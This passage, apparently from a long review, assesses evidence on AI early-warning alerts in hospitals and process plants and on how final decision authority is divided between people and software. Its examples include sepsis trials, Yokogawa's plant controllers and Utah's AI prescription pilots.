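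The researchers also left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders with very ill patients, more patients who were likely to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group than from the other group.

The researchers originally planned to compare units over time without randomising them, but switched to randomisation before the trial began. They also planned to analyse results by unit, but because patients moved between units, they analysed individual patients and allowed for the clustering. Both changes are reasonable, and the first made the trial stronger.

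A benefit is plausible, because an earlier transfer to intensive care could well save lives and CONCERN gave the whole team information that only the nurse had had. But a reduction of more than a third is much larger than this chain of steps would lead one to expect, given that nobody had to respond to the icon. Other hospitals should probably plan for a smaller reduction.

### SCREEN: a simple rule in Saudi hospitals

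The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested software alerts based on the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a rule that a nurse could apply without a computer. The rule uses breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and mental state. The software sent an alert when at least two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers also trained ward staff on the alerts.

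The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards ran the software silently for the first two months. Five wards, chosen at random, then switched to live alerts, and another five switched in each later period until all had switched. The design is popular with hospitals because every ward eventually gets the system. But patients with live alerts are, on average, admitted later than those without, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison.

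A great deal changed during the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. The live-alert group had more patients with COVID-19 on admission (11.8%, compared with 5.2% of the others) and more with weakened immune systems. The researchers lengthened two of the periods and excluded data from wards that had become intensive care units.

Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with live alerts and 3.1% without them. After the researchers adjusted for the period and the ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%). The whole benefit therefore depends on the adjustment. Some adjustment was needed, because a stepped-wedge trial requires it even in normal times and the patients with live alerts were sicker. But the reliability of the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic.

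Alerts changed treatment. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was live, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. New antibiotics went to 81% of patients with live alerts and 72% of those with silent ones. Some patients moved between wards, and staff acknowledged alerts for about 12% of the patients in the silent group, which probably made the measured difference smaller.

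There were also signs of harm. With live alerts, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency cardiac arrest call, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. Antibiotics can cause this gut infection by killing competing bacteria, so the increase is consistent with the extra prescriptions. But those prescriptions do not explain why new drug-resistant infections became less common. It is also unclear why the same alerts would lead to more arrest calls and fewer deaths, and this combination may be another effect of the pandemic.

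SCREEN shows that a hospital may not need a sophisticated model to change treatment. It did not compare qSOFA with a learned model, so it can't show which would have done more good.

### Trials in which treatment changed more than survival

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) describes a trial of reminders sent after a doctor already suspects sepsis. Hospitals have a standard set of tests and treatments, called a bundle, that staff should complete within three hours. Software at one large American hospital checked whether any part of a patient's bundle was still missing in the hour before its deadline. In alternate weeks, it paged the responsible clinician if something was missing.

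*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports that pages to clinicians raised the share of patients who got the recommended treatment orders from 21.1% to 29.6%. Death rates were nearly the same, at 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to show a difference in deaths, but the extra orders may also have gone mostly to patients for whom an hour or two made little difference. Clinicians in both groups had already seen an alert and agreed that sepsis was likely, so the trial tested reminders rather than detection. Weeks with pages alternated with weeks without, which is more predictable than a random order.

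Some alerts do not change treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of a machine-learning model that warned of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. In one group 39.0% of patients received early treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other. The alert had no material effect on the time to antibiotics or on how many patients went into shock.

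Results were better in two emergency department trials that Taj and colleagues reviewed. In an American trial with 598 sepsis patients, the software alerted the doctor and also messaged a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. A pharmacist can prepare a drug while the doctor is busy, which removes a delay that a better prediction would not. In Thailand, researchers compared a machine-learning model, displayed on a screen that all staff could see, with a rule-based alert. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

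One trial in the review did find fewer deaths. Lin and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. For half of them, software used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the risk of death, and warned the responsible doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at low risk of bias but list as a limitation that the benefit was mostly among patients the software classed as high-risk. This would be expected if the warnings worked, since the doctors received none about the other patients. A greater concern is that the trial involved only 39 doctors, who might respond differently from doctors elsewhere.

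SEPTIC, at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, is the trial best suited to settling who should get the alert, but it has not yet done so. It randomised patients to four groups, in which the software alerted the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither, so researchers can tell whether alerting both adds anything to alerting one. The software used an older sepsis rule called SIRS and showed a pop-up when the nurse or prescriber opened the chart. Patients already being treated for sepsis were left out, so the software should not get credit for repeating a doctor's suspicion.

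Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists 12,284 enrolled ward patients, and its *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists another 25,668 from emergency departments. Both parts are complete, the second since July 2024, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The main outcome is time to treatment, so even the full results may provide little evidence about deaths.

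### Comparing hospitals before and after

Most studies of warning systems are not randomised and compare patients treated before a system was introduced with patients treated afterwards. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. Electronic alerts were associated with a 22% lower risk of death.

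Alerts can cause part of such a fall by changing who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients in a month, and 20 of them die. With the new alerts, it also finds 20 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, although the hospital has not saved anyone. Other treatments may also have improved in the meantime, and hospitals often train staff and change procedures when they introduce an alert.

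Kaiser Permanente introduced its system, an early landmark, at 19 hospitals one after another. This let Escobar and colleagues (2020) compare hospitals that already had it with hospitals still waiting. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was live. A 2024 study of COMPOSER found a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis, compared with a forecast of deaths without it. Taj and colleagues judged both studies to have a moderate risk of bias. Kaiser had also hired nurses to watch the scores, so its result applies to the nurses and the software together.

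RWJBarnabas Health, in New Jersey, set the Epic Deterioration Index to notify rapid response teams automatically when a patient entered the highest risk category. Nahass and colleagues published a study of this change in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

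Other causes may have contributed to these figures. The odds of death fell by 24% before the researchers adjusted for risk and by 18% after, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjusted figure corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while stays with a rapid response call rose by 12.2 per 100. If the extra calls accounted for all the avoided deaths, roughly one in four would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Earlier calls to patients whom the team would have seen anyway could account for some of the difference, as could the staff training that came with the system. The researchers credit the whole programme, including the training, rather than the notifications alone.

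In Britain, ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports similar numbers, with a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. But it does not describe the comparison group, so the figures are hard to assess.

Researchers can get closer to a randomised trial by comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold. For example, if a hospital sends an alert at a score of 60, staff get a warning about a patient who scores 61 but not about a nearly identical patient who scores 59. Any sharp difference between such patients' outcomes probably comes from the warning. The scoping review that covers the septic-shock trial also summarises a study by Gallo and colleagues, which used this method on the Epic index. At their hospital, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet briefly and discuss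 the patient. The share of patients who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it.

This is good evidence that the alert and the meeting together had an effect, but only for patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest. It also shows that escalation is hard to use as a measure of success. At Gallo's hospital, fewer escalations looked like a benefit because staff had dealt with problems early, but in the CONCERN trial, patients had more transfers to intensive care and fewer patients died.

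### Why answered alerts look better than unanswered ones

Some researchers compare patients within the same hospital by whether staff responded to the alert. Park and colleagues did this at a university hospital in Incheon, South Korea, with DeepCARS, a model that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. Staff could choose whether to review a patient's treatment after an alert. They reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions with an alert. Cardiac arrest on the ward followed in 1.06% of these 1,409 admissions and 2.07% of the rest. The patient died in hospital in 1.70% and 2.74%, respectively.

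The two groups differed in more than the response. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm, and many of the patients without a response came in when it was off duty. Fewer staff work at those times, which could raise the risk of an arrest for reasons unrelated to the alert. These patients were also older and had worse vital signs on admission. But their early warning scores were slightly better at the time of the alert, so the differences do not all favour the software. The researchers adjusted for age, department and several other factors, but they had no data on patients' other illnesses.

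A second problem remains even if staff choose at random which patients to respond to. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 20 of them have a cardiac arrest, with the arrests spread evenly over the next 24 hours. Staff plan to see 500 of the patients, each 12 hours after the alert, and their visits have no effect. Ten of those 500 have an arrest, but five do so before staff arrive. The study counts these five as patients without a response.

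| | Patients | Arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responded | 495 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Staff did not respond | 505 | 15 | 3.0% |

A useless response now seems to cut the risk by two thirds. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient must go the first 12 hours without an arrest to be counted as having a response. In their survival analysis, Park and colleagues started the clock at the response for one group and at the alert for the other, which produces this bias.

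They also found that patients treated 20 to 24 hours after the alert did about ten times worse than those treated within four hours. The delay may explain the difference, but when staff start treatment that late, it is often because the patient has become worse. Several of the authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. A randomised trial of the software is under way at several Korean hospitals and should provide better evidence.

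The same flaw affects the best-known result for TREWS, a sepsis alert at five American hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) found that deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But a doctor may confirm quickly because the case is clear and the ward is well staffed, and both would help the patient anyway. Taj and colleagues judged the study at serious risk of bias. They made a similar point about COMPOSER, where antibiotics came faster only for alerts that the nurse intended to pass on immediately.

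A fair comparison must group patients before anyone responds, for example by whether the alert was switched on. This keeps patients whose alerts nobody answered in the alert group, where they belong, because a hospital that buys the system will also leave some alerts unanswered.

### Evidence from control rooms

For plants, the controlled evidence comes almost entirely from simulators. In one series of experiments, 92 participants had to deal with faults as they developed in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some groups had alarms ranked by priority. Some had procedures on the screen, where they are quicker to find than in a binder. Others also had advice from an AI system.

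Mietkiewicz and colleagues built the adviser from an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults to the readings they would cause and to the likely results of each action. They then refined its advice with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Participants with the advice performed better and had a lower mental workload, but they could lose track of what was happening in the plant if they relied too heavily on the advice. The lower workload is therefore only partly a benefit, since some of the effort the adviser saves would have gone into understanding the fault.

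Simulators let researchers repeat the same fault for every participant, which isn't possible in a real plant. But a participant in an experiment expects something to go wrong within the session, while a console operator may wait months for a serious fault, which may then come in the middle of a night shift. Nobody gets hurt if the participant makes a mistake. The experiment's designers also choose the faults, so the AI adviser is likely to have a suitable answer for each. An operator with twenty years at one plant may gain less from advice than someone who has just learned the controls.

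There is almost no field evidence on whether AI warnings reduce accidents at working plants, and no published study seems to show that they do. The reports on Milford Haven and Toledo are good evidence that too many alarms can make a disaster worse, but they can't show that a predictive model would have prevented one. The pilot of Honeywell's assistant at Port Arthur had no comparison group.

Accidents are too rare for an ordinary trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system halves the accident rate, researchers would need to observe about 47 accidents in plants without it and 24 in plants with it. If a plant without the system averages one serious accident every 100 years, they would need to follow 470 plants in each group for ten years.

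Plants could instead count more frequent events, such as trips, or measure how much time a reading spends outside its limits. A refinery could show operators the predictions in randomly chosen weeks, hide them in the others, and compare the number of compressor trips. The engineers would have to limit such a test to upsets that the plant's automatic protection can handle, because few people would agree to hide a warning of an explosion.

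## What it means for a human to make the final decision

In the hospital studies described so far, clinicians chose the treatment after the warning arrived. People often call this keeping a human in the loop, but the phrase is loose. It covers both a doctor who assesses a patient before renewing a prescription and one whose name is on a renewal that software has already sent to the pharmacy.

### Five grades of authority

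In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Five grades adapted from this scale are enough to describe most systems in hospitals and plants.

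| Grade | What the software does | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a reading, score or warning | Nothing happens | CONCERN's coloured icon |
| Recommends | Suggests an action | Nothing happens | Alarm guidance at Port Arthur |
| Acts on approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees | Nothing happens | A prescription waiting for a doctor's approval |
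| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | The action goes ahead | A controller that will cut the feed in two minutes unless the operator cancels |
| Acts and reports | Acts, then tells a person | The action has already happened | The automatic call to the response team at RWJBarnabas |

The largest practical difference is between software that acts only if a person approves and software that acts unless a person vetoes. Suppose the software proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator judges perfectly but is too busy to answer 20 of the proposals, 18 of them right and 2 wrong. If the software needs approval, 72 right actions go ahead, the other 18 do not, and no wrong ones do. If it acts unless vetoed, all 90 right actions go ahead, along with 2 wrong ones. In this example, requiring approval is safer only if a wrong action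 does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one.

In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, added that a single grade is not enough to describe a system. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a typical ward, a nurse measures the blood pressure, software calculates the risk, and a doctor chooses the treatment. An infusion pump may then automatically deliver a dose that a person chose. If software chooses the action and a nurse must follow its instruction, the nurse carries out a decision she did not make.

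### Three hard cases

At RWJBarnabas Health, the software calls the rapid response team, and the team chooses the treatment. These two decisions have different grades. The software only informs the choice of treatment, but for the call it acts and reports, without waiting for anyone on the ward to agree. The call is easy to undo, because a team that finds a stable patient can leave. It still takes the team away from other work, so the software partly decides how the team spends its time.

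A clinician who accepts every recommendation is harder to classify. If the software is right 99% of the time, 50 recommendations in a row have about a 60% chance of containing no errors, so a careful clinician could easily accept them all. If it is right 95% of the time, that chance is only 8%, and 50 acceptances in a row suggest that the clinician isn't checking. The classification depends on what the clinician would do with a bad recommendation. A hospital could test this by putting known errors into training cases and counting how many the clinician accepts. If the clinician accepts them all, the software makes the final decision in practice, whatever the hospital's policy.

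The third case is an action that goes ahead if nobody answers, such as the controller that will cut the feed in two minutes. On a quiet night, an operator who reads the message and lets the time run out has probably agreed. In an alarm flood like the one at Toledo, silence more likely means the operator has not read the message. The same setting can therefore leave the final decision with a person in normal operation but not during an emergency.

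### What real authority requires

In all three cases, a person can have the formal right to decide without actually making the decision. To have real authority, the person needs enough information to judge the case independently of the recommendation. A doctor who sees only the word "renew" has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing. The person also needs time to use the information before the action takes effect, and enough competence to recognise a bad recommendation.

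The person making the final decision also needs the power to refuse, which requires both a control that stops the action and permission to use it. After the Toledo refinery accident, the CSB recommended that the refinery tell employees they could stop unsafe work. This addressed permission, since the operators already had the controls.

Finally, people must be able to override the system without penalty. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to explain every override in writing, but not acceptances, and circulates a list of the doctors who override most. A doctor who is unsure will tend to accept, even though nobody has forbidden an override. The hospital can still review decisions that turn out badly, as long as it reviews overrides and acceptances in the same way.

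A person may meet these conditions for one decision and not for the next. A doctor may have time to check each recommendation during a morning clinic but not while covering several wards at four in the morning.

### Yokogawa's controllers

The standard automatic controller in plants, known as PID, adjusts a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long the difference has lasted and how fast it is changing. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, changes in the weather disturbed the liquid level in a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Neither PID nor more advanced methods could manage two of the column's valves, so experienced operators set them by hand.

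Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, gave this job to a reinforcement-learning controller. The software first learned on a simulation of the plant. It then recommended settings, which operators typed into the control system themselves. In the last step, it moved the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023.

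Yokogawa's (2023) announcement reports 40% less steam use than under manual control and no problems during the test, although the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. These are the companies' own figures. A year without a problem on one column is statistically compatible with a true average of up to three problems a year. The two accounts also differ on how well the controller coped with changes to the plant. According to the announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, but according to the other account, a new version started up afterwards.

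Operators can stop the AI controller and return to normal operation, and the plant has kept its separate safety equipment. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They weren't sure they were allowed to stop it, and an unfamiliar move might have been a mistake or an improvement. They later became comfortable with it, perhaps because they understood it better or because they had stopped questioning it.

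The option to turn the AI off also depends on the operators' skill. The ordinary control system could never manage these two valves, so someone has to set them by hand when the AI is off.

Yokogawa has since installed a larger system at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes how the software took over one section after another, in three phases, until it controlled the core process. The controllers work through the existing control system, so the plant's safety functions still apply. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and needed fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

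At both plants, the software controls the valves, but people decide whether it should be running. An operator can use that authority well only with some sign that the controller is going wrong and enough time to take over.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has set out an unusually explicit plan for transferring a doctor's decision to software. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI began handling repeat prescriptions in January 2026. Doctronic's AI is not an early-warning system, but it raises the same question of when a person has to approve what software proposes.

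A patient who wants a prescription renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners and antidepressants.

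The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. A newer pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further by letting software issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. The table lists the Nolla Health stages as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them.

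| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (first 250 patients) | A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out (100 patients) |
| 2 | Software issues renewals, and doctors review all of them afterwards (next 1,000 patients) | Software issues prescriptions, and a doctor reviews them daily (500 patients) |
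| 3 | Software issues renewals, and doctors review 5–10% each month | Software issues prescriptions, and doctors review a sample each week |

The state has since made Doctronic's first stage stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the second stage. The same page lists stricter rules for pilots like Nolla's than the table does. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before it can issue prescriptions alone.

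In both pilots, the software needs a person's approval before it acts in the first stage, but afterwards it acts without waiting for approval and reports what it did. Some human control remains in Doctronic's later stages, because pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a doctor.

Reviewing a sample is a reasonable way to measure average quality, but it protects few individual patients. Suppose the software issues 5,000 renewals in a month and five of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and the patient may have taken the drug before the review.

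A licensed doctor's name is on every renewal, even in the later stages. The state explains that the doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI in advance. With a protocol, the software decides each case using a rule the doctor has set. Setting the rule is real authority, much like choosing an alert threshold, but the doctor has no information about the particular patient and no chance to refuse the renewal.

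### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and confirm that the drug still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), recalled the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it".

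The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the main reason was that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the software must make the checks the board listed, and that the board's role is advisory.

The main reason applies only to the first stage. After that, no doctor will see most renewals before the patient gets the drug, which was the board's underlying concern. The point about the checks is a better answer, because the software should be compared with what doctors do now. Doctronic's proposal to the state says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than the current process.

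Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, but the second review could only raise this figure because one approval was enough.

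Out of every 100 requests, the first doctor held up about six that the software would have renewed, and the second doctor wasn't satisfied with about two of those either. In the second stage, all of the requests the first doctor held up would go to the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. The disagreements are some evidence that the doctors were using real authority and not approving everything. But the doctors work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

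The doctors judged 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. Like lowering an alert threshold, this would help some patients, but the software might also approve renewals that it now correctly refuses.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses in the system that someone could deliberately exploit, and the office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

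Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026. Its agreement ran until October, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions, but neither side seems to have announced one by early December. Nolla's pilot began in the autumn and runs until October 2027. Two other pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not started by early October. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. In its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah asks for help with about 40 new proposals.

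### The argument for human final authority

Behind the dispute in Utah is the general argument for leaving final decisions to people. It has four premises:

1. People add knowledge that the model lacks.
2. People catch the model's errors.
3. People can act in time to change the outcome.
4. Someone must be answerable for the decision.

The first two claims are reasons to expect better decisions when a person makes the final one. They depend on the third, because knowledge gained after the patient has collapsed or the column has overflowed doesn't help. All three are about what people do in practice, so evidence can count against them, and they may be true only for some tasks.

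Unlike the others, the fourth could hold even if the model made better decisions than any doctor. But it doesn't by itself show that a person must decide each case. A company, or a doctor who set the rules in advance, could answer for the software's decisions, as Utah's arrangement assumes.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, relies mostly on the first and fourth premises. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he says that "physicians have to be in the loop". The association's new framework also lists human connection among a doctor's lasting responsibilities. Human connection is a good reason to keep doctors involved in care,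 but a doctor could explain a decision and comfort a patient without having made the decision.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a similar position in a 2024 policy paper. It argued that AI should complement the reasoning and decisions of doctors and other clinicians, not replace them. Both organisations have a professional interest in the answer, as do the companies that sell the software, so their arguments need checking against evidence.

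### Two rival views

Some critics would give the final decision to whichever decides better, person or software. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A person who reviews its decisions corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. The review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

A reviewer who corrects half of a model's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers is useful when the model is wrong 5% of the time. In 100 cases, the review removes 2.5 errors and adds 1.9. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer removes 1 error and adds almost 2, so the review now does more harm than good even though the reviewer is no less skilled. Axios describes an opinion piece in *JAMA* which argues that AI already provides better care than doctors or soon will, and that keeping doctors in the loop may make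 outcomes worse.

The formula, however, gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who adds several trivial errors but catches the one that would have killed a patient is still worth having. When the most serious cases are rare, it is also hard to tell whether the reviewer or the AI makes better decisions.

The other view is that people and software should each have authority over different tasks. Utah follows a version of this, since its office is less willing to test software for tasks where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Plants already divide authority this way among automatic controllers, human operators and automatic shutdown systems.

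Dividing authority is difficult because someone has to notice when a case falls outside the software's task. In the Utah pilots, the software usually has to notice this itself, then stop and pass the case to a doctor. Nolla's system is supposed to treat only mild and moderate acne. In the second stage, if it mistakes another skin disease for acne, a doctor may not see the case until the daily review, after the prescription has gone out.

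## Whether human judgement improves on the model

The first premise of the argument for giving people the final decision is that they add knowledge the model lacks. Even where they do, decisions may not improve, because people can also overrule the model when it is right.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews all its answers, corrects 5 of the 10 errors and wrongly reverses 9 of the 90 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

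This doctor is five times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, which takes real skill. But the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the ratio would have to be more than nine. For a model with accuracy a, the condition is:

reversal rate on wrong answers / reversal rate on right answers > a / (1 − a)

People improve on a model's accuracy only if the share of its errors they correct is large enough relative to the share of its right answers they spoil. The minimum ratio is 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A doctor who catches half of the second model's errors can spoil only about one in 200 of its right answers before accuracy falls below the model's own. If the errors the doctor catches do ten times as much harm as the ones the doctor introduces, the minimum ratio for reducing harm is ten times lower.

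### What people know that the software doesn't

A person and a model achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that this standard is relative. A doctor and a model that are each right half the time would meet it if they were right 55% of the time together, however long the consultation took.

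A person and a model together usually do better than either alone only when the person has information that the model lacks. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and a field operator can hear a pump rattling. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, quotes Adam Rodman, a Boston doctor who studies medical AI, on hearing the hesitation in patients' voices.

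A second, independent judgement can be very valuable even if neither judgement is very accurate alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%, which may be enough to justify treatment.

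Clinicians often describe knowledge of this kind as instinct. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), the consultant Jolene Ackerson recalls patients in a neurological intensive care unit whose scans and consciousness scores had not changed. She felt that something was wrong, acted on it, and believes that doing so changed the outcomes. Her account is evidence that clinicians can notice things the data don't show. But the break-even calculation also requires the number of times she acted on a similar feeling and the patient was fine, and people rarely remember those cases.

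The Vanderbilt pager messages and the plant shift logs, which improved software's predictions, provide more systematic evidence. In both cases, though, the software used what people knew, and nobody needed the final say. A 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, summarised in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, didn't need a person to have the final say either. The researchers pooled diagnoses from clinicians and language models, and the pooled answers were more accurate than those of either group alone. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, pooling worked because people and AI made systematically different errors.

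These results support the first premise as a claim about what people know. Leaving the final decision to people is justified only if they also combine that knowledge with the model's output better than a formula would.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A common mistake in combining evidence is to count it twice. Suppose 10% of a group of patients have sepsis, and a high lactate result multiplies the odds by six. The odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, so a patient with a high result has a 40% risk. The software uses the same result and also estimates 40%. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by six again, they become 36:9, a risk of 80%, even though the software's estimate added no new information.

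Control room operators can also count the same evidence twice. An operator might see a low temperature reading on a column and a soft sensor estimate of too much butane, and treat them as two separate signs of the same problem. If the soft sensor's estimate was calculated from that temperature reading, a faulty thermometer could explain both.

Economists call this correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of it:

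1. A doctor wants to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is. Many small, independent clues bear on it.
2. The doctor has some of the clues and the AI has some. The more clues either of them has, the higher the precision of their estimate (the inverse of its variance).
3. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. At 0, everything the AI adds is new, and at 1, nothing is.
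4. The doctor knows how precise each estimate is but treats the two as independent, and averages them on that basis.

Let p₀ be the precision of what is known before anyone looks at the patient, p_D the doctor's precision and p_A the AI's. The average squared errors are:

doctor alone = 1 / (p₀ + p_D)

AI alone = 1 / (p₀ + p_A)

doctor with AI = 1/T + 2λp_A/T², where T = p₀ + p_D + p_A

The second term in the last formula is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The table applies the formulas to a case in which p₀ and p_D are both 1 and the doctor already has two thirds of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

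| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who counts shared clues twice | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

For a doctor who double-counts, the weak AI in the first row does slight harm, so the hospital would do better to withhold its advice. In the second row, the AI is as good as the doctor, and the two together do better than either alone. In the third, the AI is good enough that the doctor's double-counting makes its answer worse, so the AI should decide alone.

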